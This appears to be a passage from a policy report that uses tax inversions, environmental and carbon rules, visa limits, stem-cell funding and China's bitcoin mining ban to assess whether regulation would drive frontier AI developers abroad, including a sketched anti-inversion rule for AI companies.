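The office also predicted that inversions and other ways of moving profits would cost the government $12 billion in 2027, or 2.5 per cent of corporate tax revenue. It did not estimate the cost of inversions separately. It published the forecast three months before the 2017 law changed the tax system, so the figure is no longer a useful estimate of what inversions cost.

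The evidence on the individual rules is mixed. Inversions stopped after the 2004 act but resumed in 2005 and reached seven in 2012. The September 2014 notice did more to stop large deals. Only four of the ten companies that had announced inversions that year completed them, although some of the others gave up for other reasons, such as failing to agree terms. Companies proposed at least 14 more inversions by January 2017 and completed 11 of them by the end of 2016. Many companies structured their mergers to stay below the 60 per cent ownership threshold. The Pacific Research Institute's *Who's Afraid of Anti-Inversion Rules?* notes that several pending deals survived the April 2016 rules that stopped Pfizer's.

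Sunga (2016), a student thesis, examined how share prices responded to the rules. The shares of foreign merger targets did not react significantly to the 2014 and 2015 notices but did react to the 2016 rules. This fits the Pfizer case, but share prices measure investors' expectations rather than how many companies stayed.

Three of the six companies that dropped their 2014 inversions later sold themselves to foreign buyers. If a foreign company takes over an American one and pays its shareholders in cash, the group gets a foreign parent and section 7874 does not apply. International Business Times relayed a Financial Times report that foreign takeovers of American companies rose after the September 2014 notice. Mergers of all kinds were increasing at the time, so the timing is weak evidence that the notice caused the rise.

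There is better evidence that tax made foreign takeovers attractive in general. In *Does U.S. Foreign Earnings Lockout Advantage Foreign Acquirers?*, Bird, Edwards and Shevlin (2017) studied 4,611 acquisitions of listed American companies from 1995 to 2010. The more untaxed profit a company held abroad, the likelier its buyer was to be foreign. An increase of one standard deviation in that profit raised the likelihood by 12 per cent, for example from 10 in 100 to about 11. The data end before the Treasury's notices, so the study shows that companies had a reason to switch to takeovers but not how many did.

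A foreign takeover can harm the country more than an inversion. The Congressional Budget Office points out that a business is more likely to move some of its work abroad when control passes to foreigners.

After the 2017 law, inversions and foreign takeovers of American companies both declined. A PwC analysis in Tax Notes (2020) found that American companies spent 50 per cent more a year on foreign acquisitions in 2018 and 2019 than in the previous two years. Marples and Gravelle cite the same analysis as showing that foreign acquisitions of American companies fell by 25 per cent. The American Action Forum's *Recalling Inversions* (2021) reported no known major inversions since the law.

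The Treasury's 2016 rules helped reduce inversions. Irish acquisitions of American businesses fell from $176 billion in 2015 to $35 billion in 2016 and $7 billion in 2017. The fall came mostly before the 2017 tax law, although a few huge deals can distort such figures. But the 2017 law reduced the incentive to have a foreign parent, whereas the 2016 rules had mainly made one way of getting one more expensive. Some companies still leave for reasons unrelated to their own tax bills. The International Tax Review's *Foreign investors pressure young US businesses into inversions* reports that fast-growing companies invert to attract foreign capital.

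### An equivalent rule for AI developers

A similar rule for AI could cover any foreign company that acquires substantially all of an American frontier developer's weights, code and contracts. The new parent would count as American if any of three things stayed largely the same:

- Ownership: the developer's former shareholders hold at least 60 per cent of the new parent.
- Staff: at least half of the research staff, by number or by pay, still work in the United States.
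- Compute: at least half of the computing power the group uses for training and serving models is in the United States.

The compute test would have to count the computing power a developer uses, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs. The rule could also copy the retroactive date in section 7874 and apply from the day Congress announced it. A developer could then not escape the rule just by leaving before the law passed, though the government could not punish the developer for acts that were legal at the time.

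If a Californian developer created a British parent with the same shareholders but kept 80 per cent of its researchers and 85 per cent of its computing in the United States, the rule would treat the parent as American on all three tests. A similar Chinese rule might have covered Manus's re-incorporation in Singapore, if enough of its owners had stayed the same.

The sketch is stricter than section 7874, which exempts a company with unchanged owners if it has enough business in its new country. Under the sketch, the developer would still count as American because of its shareholders, even if it moved all its staff and computing to London. Congress has considered similar wording for tax. Marples and Gravelle describe several bills that would treat a merged company as American if its former US shareholders held more than half of it, or if its management stayed mainly in the United States.

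A fairer version would exempt a developer with at least 25 per cent of its staff and computing in the new country. This threshold would be hard to fake. If Anthropic had kept all 1,400 megawatts of its late-2025 computing in the United States, it would have needed about 470 megawatts more in Britain to reach 25 per cent, and that capacity would take years to build.

The rule would not cover founders who start a new company abroad, because that company acquires nothing from an American developer. It also would not cover researchers who resign and join a foreign laboratory, even if hundreds went to the same one.

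An outright sale would pass the ownership test too. If a British company paid cash for a developer's weights and code, the developer's shareholders would own none of the buyer. The staff and compute tests might still cover the buyer, but only until it moved enough of the work to Britain. A foreign buyer could also avoid a full acquisition by copying Microsoft's 2024 deal with the AI start-up Inflection. Microsoft paid about $650 million, mainly to license Inflection's models, and hired most of its staff without buying the company. The government could review some such deals on national security grounds.

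Experience with tax inversions suggests that if a rule blocked re-incorporation abroad, developers would make more use of other routes, such as sale to a foreign company. A government that wanted to keep frontier research at home might then prefer a developer that had re-incorporated under a British parent but kept its researchers in California to one that a foreign company had bought and moved.

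### Why export law may not need the rule

Congress enacted section 7874 because a company could change what the United States could tax by putting itself under a new foreign parent. But weights trained in California stay subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) no matter who owns the developer, so the Bureau of Industry and Security could control them again without changing its definition of an American company.

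Having a foreign parent can bring more of a developer's transactions under US control. Sending the weights to the parent is an export, and the parent's ownership counts as the foreign interest that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) requires.

BIS could weaken its own controls if it treated that parent as American for all purposes. The November 2026 chip rule exempts companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. A developer that had moved its headquarters to London could claim this exemption if the law still treated it as American. An anti-inversion rule in export law would therefore have to keep a developer's duties in place while ending privileges such as this exemption.

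The rule would do more in a law that placed duties on American developers as companies, such as a duty to admit government evaluators. Without the rule, a group might move its future models outside that law by putting itself under a new British parent. Congress could also prevent this by applying the duties to every developer that sells in the United States, but that would not cover a developer that had given up its American customers.

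## How often regulation makes firms move

Inversions are unusually easy to count because each one requires a public transaction, and there had been 60 by 2015. Most other responses to regulation leave less evidence. A company that dislikes a rule can threaten to leave, build its next plant abroad, or move work out of the country over several years without saying why. Economists have mostly studied new investment abroad. They find that regulation has small effects on average and larger effects on firms that can move cheaply.

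### Why moves are hard to count

Companies that publicly threaten to leave usually do so because they want to change the law. If legislators give way, nobody learns whether the company would have left. A company that is moving work abroad has less reason to announce it, since the news could upset staff, customers and officials.

Firms that do move tend to have several reasons. In July 2024 Elon Musk said he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and the social network X from California to Texas, and called a new Californian law on schools and gender identity the "final straw". But Texas also has no personal income tax, and SpaceX already had a launch site there, so attributing the move to the schools law would overstate the law's effect.

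Investment can shift abroad while regulation tightens without regulation being the cause. German manufacturers held 52 per cent of their foreign equity capital outside the European Economic Area in 2005 and 68 per cent in 2022, according to the Bundesbank's *What impact does European climate policy have on German foreign direct investment?* (2024). Europe tightened its climate rules over the same years, but Asian and American markets also grew, and the bank found no significant sign that the rules had caused the shift.

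The strictness of a rule is also hard to measure. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*, a 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, points out that surveys of firms' spending on pollution control leave out the firms that closed. Governments may also exempt the exporters they most fear losing, which makes strict rules look harmless.

The better studies compare two groups of similar firms, only one of which faces the rule. If the regulated firms' foreign assets grow by 20 per cent and the others' by 14 per cent, the researcher attributes the difference of 6 percentage points to the rule. This method removes trends common to both groups, but the attribution is correct only if nothing else affected just one of them.

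Most of these studies measure investment and hiring, not departures. An American chemical company that builds a plant in Belgium is still an American company with an American head office. The results are therefore better evidence of where an AI developer might put its next office or data centre than of whether it would leave.

### Environmental rules

The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970 led to national limits on four air pollutants in the United States. If a county exceeds a limit, its polluting factories face much stricter rules than similar factories in cleaner counties. In *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, Hanna (2010) used this difference to study American multinationals from 1966 to 1999. She found that regulation led them to increase their foreign assets by 5.3 per cent and their foreign output by 9 per cent.

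According to the 2006 version of the paper, Hanna matched 2,235 firms to their American factories and compared firms within the same industry, so an oil shock that hit a whole industry would not distort the result. The extra foreign assets came to about 0.6 per cent of the multinationals' domestic assets in polluting industries. Heavily regulated firms did not favour developing countries, although those countries usually had weaker rules.

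Her estimate could be too low for a nationwide rule, because some firms could escape by moving to a cleaner American county. It is probably too high for firms in general, since the sample includes only companies that produced abroad at some point in the period.

Firms are more likely to move to escape regulation when they don't have to go far. Dechezleprêtre and Sato describe research on New York State in which a county that failed the air standards attracted nearly 63 per cent fewer relocating plants than a county that met them. But a study of new plants across the country found no systematic effect of differences in regulation between states. A neighbouring county is more likely than a distant one to offer similar workers, customers and roads. By the same reasoning, a Californian AI developer would find it far easier to escape a state law by moving to Nevada than to escape a federal law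 by moving to Britain.

Compliance is also cheap compared with moving. American steel, paper and oil-refining companies spent about 1 per cent of their turnover on complying with environmental rules in 2005, and the average for all manufacturing was 0.4 per cent. Few companies would abandon a refinery to save 1 per cent of turnover. Dechezleprêtre and Sato conclude that the rules do affect trade and plant location in some polluting industries, but that the effects are small compared with other influences. They find the evidence on foreign investment inconclusive.

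### The European carbon market

Since 2005 the European Union has required power stations and large factories to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Companies warned that this would drive industry out of Europe. The system excludes smaller installations, so researchers can compare regulated companies with similar ones just below the size limit.

Koch and Basse Mama (2019), in *Does the EU Emissions Trading System induce investment leakage?*, estimated how the system affected German multinationals' investment outside the EU. The average effect was −0.2 per cent, though with a wide margin of error. A small number of firms with less capital tied up in plant and machinery increased their investment outside the EU by 52 per cent, give or take 47 percentage points. *Little to no evidence for alleged industrial exodus due to climate policy* (2019), published by MCC, the institute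 behind the study, reports that these firms were in fairly clean industries such as mechanical engineering and produced only 3 per cent of the German emissions that the system covers. The heavy emitters had the most to gain from leaving, but their plants were also the most expensive to replace.

The same study found that regulated firms increased their number of affiliates outside the EU by 28 per cent, give or take 24 percentage points. Koch and Basse Mama suggest that the firms were preparing for possible moves later.

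Several other studies find no large-scale relocation. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2022) examined the regional emissions of 1,122 companies, including 261 under the EU emissions trading system, and found no sign that emissions had shifted out of Europe. *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that regulated manufacturers cut their emissions by 14 to 16 per cent without a detectable fall in economic activity.

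More recent work is less reassuring. Känzig, Marenz and Olbert (2024), in *Carbon Leakage to Developing Countries*, followed more than 1,500 multinationals with almost 16,000 African subsidiaries between 2010 and 2019. A one-standard-deviation increase in a company's exposure to European carbon prices raised emissions around its African subsidiaries by more than 2 per cent. The companies also invested less in Europe, but their worldwide investment stayed about the same. *The pollution haven effect and investment leakage* (2022) reports that investment moved out during the stricter 2013–2020 phase of the EU's emissions trading system. The Bundesbank, however, found no such response among German companies to the reforms that began that phase.

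*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) pools results from Europe, China and the United States. It finds no significant effect on international trade or on emissions within companies, but a clear effect on where firms invest. The size of that effect is hard to interpret because the four studies behind it measured investment in different ways. In China's regional trial schemes, investment moved even though permits cost only about $5 a tonne, perhaps because unregulated provinces were close by, as in New York.

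Carbon pricing probably moved some new investment and very few existing plants. But for years the EU gave vulnerable industries many of their permits for free, so these studies show how firms responded to a fairly mild rule.

### Visa limits and foreign hiring

Skilled staff are easier to move than a steelworks. In 2004 the annual limit on new H-1B visas fell from 195,000 to 65,000. Glennon (2020), in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, estimates that for every 100 visas the government refused, the average multinational hired about 40 employees abroad, and the most international companies hired about 90.

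Glennon combined visa records with data on 2,263 American multinationals and analysed them in two ways. The first analysis compared companies that had relied heavily on H-1B visas before 2004 with companies that had not applied for any. After the visa limit fell, the heavy users increased their foreign employment by 27 per cent more than the other group. Foreign employment had followed similar trends in both groups beforehand, and the gap widened as the limit became tighter.

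The second design used the lotteries that the government held in 2007 and 2008, when it received too many applications in the first few days. Since chance determined which companies got their workers, a difference in later hiring is unlikely to reflect a difference in business plans. In both designs, companies hired more people at existing foreign offices and opened offices in new countries, with most of the growth in Canada, India and China.

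Here the public warnings were fairly accurate. Microsoft opened a development centre near Vancouver in 2007 and linked it to American visa limits. Amazon said in 2017 that it was considering placing staff in other countries. Both companies were talking about moving jobs, though, and kept their headquarters in the United States. In August 2026 the Trump administration proposed an H-1B fee of about $103,000, which could also push jobs overseas, according to a Wharton economist cited in *The Trump administration proposes $103,000 fee for H1-B visas* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

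### Stem-cell research after 2001

Limits on research itself are closer to a control on AI development. In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create new lines with private or state money.

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) used scientific citations to estimate how much follow-on research the United States would have produced without the policy. American output fell 35 to 40 per cent below the expected level, according to ITIF (2012), a technology think tank. The gap narrowed after 2003. Furman and colleagues attribute the recovery to researchers at elite American institutions and to others who worked with foreign partners. Many scientists thus got access to the restricted work through a colleague abroad instead of emigrating.

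Some stem-cell scientists did leave the United States. Roger Pedersen, a leading stem-cell biologist, moved from San Francisco to Cambridge, England, in 2001. Aaron Levine, a policy researcher, reported in 2006 that American stem-cell scientists received many more job offers from abroad than biologists in less disputed fields. His results are better evidence of foreign demand than of an exodus, because a job offer does not show that a scientist moved. In a later survey of several hundred stem-cell scientists, Levine found that repeated policy changes had also harmed people who worked on less contentious cells.

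The comparison with AI has limits because a university biologist could continue with a modest private grant or lab space in Cambridge, while a frontier AI researcher needs a share of a very large computing cluster.

### China's ban on bitcoin mining

Computing hardware can cross borders quickly under the right conditions. Bitcoin miners compete to process transactions and earn new coins, using specialised machines. Each machine weighs about as much as a large suitcase and works independently of the others. It earns the same coins in Texas as in Sichuan, and it needs little more than electricity and an ordinary internet connection.

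On 21 May 2021 a committee of China's cabinet called for a crackdown on mining. During the following weeks, Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang, Sichuan and other regions ordered mines to close. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, estimated each country's share of the network's computing power:

| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
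|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% |

China's share had already fallen from about 75 per cent in September 2019, so the ban sped up an existing decline.

These shares also make the move look faster than it was. The Cambridge centre found that the whole network's computing power fell by 38 per cent in June 2021, then rose by 20 per cent over July and August. If the network had 100 units before the ban, it had about 74 in August. The American share doubled, but American computing power rose only from about 17 units to 26. China lost about 46 units, and countries outside China, including America, gained about 20. Some of that gain came from new machines that foreign miners had ordered before the ban.

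The network passed its earlier peak around the end of the year, so the replacement took roughly six months. Some companies moved sooner. BIT Mining, which had operated in Sichuan, delivered its first 320 machines to Kazakhstan in June. Many machines waited in warehouses, mainly because sites lacked space and electricity. Kazakhstan soon ran short of power and cut off its miners in January 2022, so some had to move again.

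Not all the miners left China. The country's reported share of the network jumped from zero in August to 22 per cent in September, and nobody could have rebuilt that much capacity in a month. The Cambridge centre suggested that miners had stayed in China and hidden their location behind foreign internet addresses until they felt confident enough to use Chinese ones. In November 2025 Reuters, citing the industry tracker Hashrate Index, reported that China's share was back to about 14 per cent.

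The location data are rough. The Cambridge centre got them from a few mining pools (groups of miners who share their earnings) that covered less than half of the network. It inferred each miner's country from an internet address, which a virtual private network can change. The centre doubted the high figures for Germany and Ireland, where it knew of little large-scale mining.

An AI developer could not move as easily as the miners did, because the chips it uses have to work together and mostly belong to cloud companies. The Chinese government also wanted mining to stop and did not try to keep the machines, whereas a state that controls model weights wants to keep the technology at home.

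### Threats and outcomes in AI

AI companies have so far threatened to leave more often than they have left. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in London how the company would respond to the draft EU AI Act. "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating," he said, according to Time. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The company announced an office in Dublin that September and later opened others in the EU.

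Altman was talking about withdrawing from a market, not relocating. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a covered model in the EU, so OpenAI could not avoid it by moving. European companies had more operations in the EU to move. In June 2023 more than 150 executives, from firms such as Siemens and Airbus, warned in an open letter that the Act could drive innovative companies abroad. Mistral, the most prominent European model developer, also criticised the draft but stayed in Paris.

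The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the voluntary code that explains how to comply. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. None of them left the EU. The European Commission could not fine model developers under these provisions until August 2026, so this is an early result.

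Some companies have responded to regulation by withholding products. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month in 2023 after the data protection authority objected to how it handled personal data, then restored the service with new privacy notices and age checks. In 2024 Meta published Llama models that could interpret images but did not license them to people or companies based in the EU. It blamed European regulation, which it called unpredictable. For a company with customers in many countries, holding back one product is much cheaper than moving, and easier to reverse.

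Critics gave similar warnings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that it could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had paused talks about expanding its San Francisco offices because of uncertainty about regulation. Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, replied that the bill covered any company doing business in California, so developers would not avoid it by moving out of the state.

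Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, so nobody knows which developers would have left California if it had become law. OpenAI took another large building in San Francisco that autumn. The warning that developers would leave may have been empty, or the veto may have removed their reason to go.

A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill and published its compliance framework before the law took effect in January 2026. No frontier developer seems to have left California because of it. But the law is a weak test of whether regulation makes firms move, because many of the companies were already publishing such frameworks and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

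OpenAI had a more serious conflict with the state over its plan to become a more conventional for-profit company, which required the cooperation of California's attorney general. In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that executives had discussed leaving California as a last resort. OpenAI denied having such plans. In October, the attorney general agreed not to oppose the restructuring, and Altman said he had assured him that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if the state sued. The possibility of leaving was probably more useful to OpenAI in negotiations than as an actual plan.

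### How frontier developers score

Firms are more likely to move when their assets travel easily, moving costs little, the rules at home and abroad differ greatly, and they can keep their access to the home market. All four conditions held for Bitcoin miners in China in 2021. Their machines fitted in a shipping container, they would have had to close if they stayed, and they sold to a worldwide network, so they had no Chinese customers to lose.

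Frontier developers have both mobile and fixed assets. Weights are easier to move than a mining machine, and researchers can work in another country once they have visas. But training depends on data centres that are mostly in the United States, so developers are more like the German heavy emitters than like the engineering firms that invested abroad.

Moving a whole company is expensive, but opening its next office abroad costs much less. Anthropic and OpenAI already have staff in London, so they resemble the international companies that created a foreign job for nearly every visa they were refused. A limit on foreign researchers would probably move a good deal of hiring abroad within a year or two. Training would move more slowly, as developers decided where to build their next sites.

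National rules differ little for now, since the United States no longer has a specific control on weights. But the gap can widen suddenly, as it did when the June 2026 order took Anthropic's two best models off the market in an evening. Polluting factories, by comparison, faced an extra cost of around 1 per cent of turnover. None of the statistical studies covers a rule as severe as the June order, so their small average effects are a poor guide to how a developer would respond if it expected such orders regularly.

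Whether a developer that relocates keeps access to its home market depends on the type of rule. A developer that moved to escape an export or publication control could in principle continue selling to Americans, whereas a law on sales would still apply after the move. The government could also take away market access as a punishment, and a developer with mostly American revenue would have to take that risk seriously.

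Small developers of open-weight models score higher on nearly every feature because they have much less to replace. If a state banned the publication of model weights, they would also face the largest difference between its rules and those elsewhere, because the ban would stop them from releasing their main product. If such a ban made any AI companies leave, these developers would probably be among the first.
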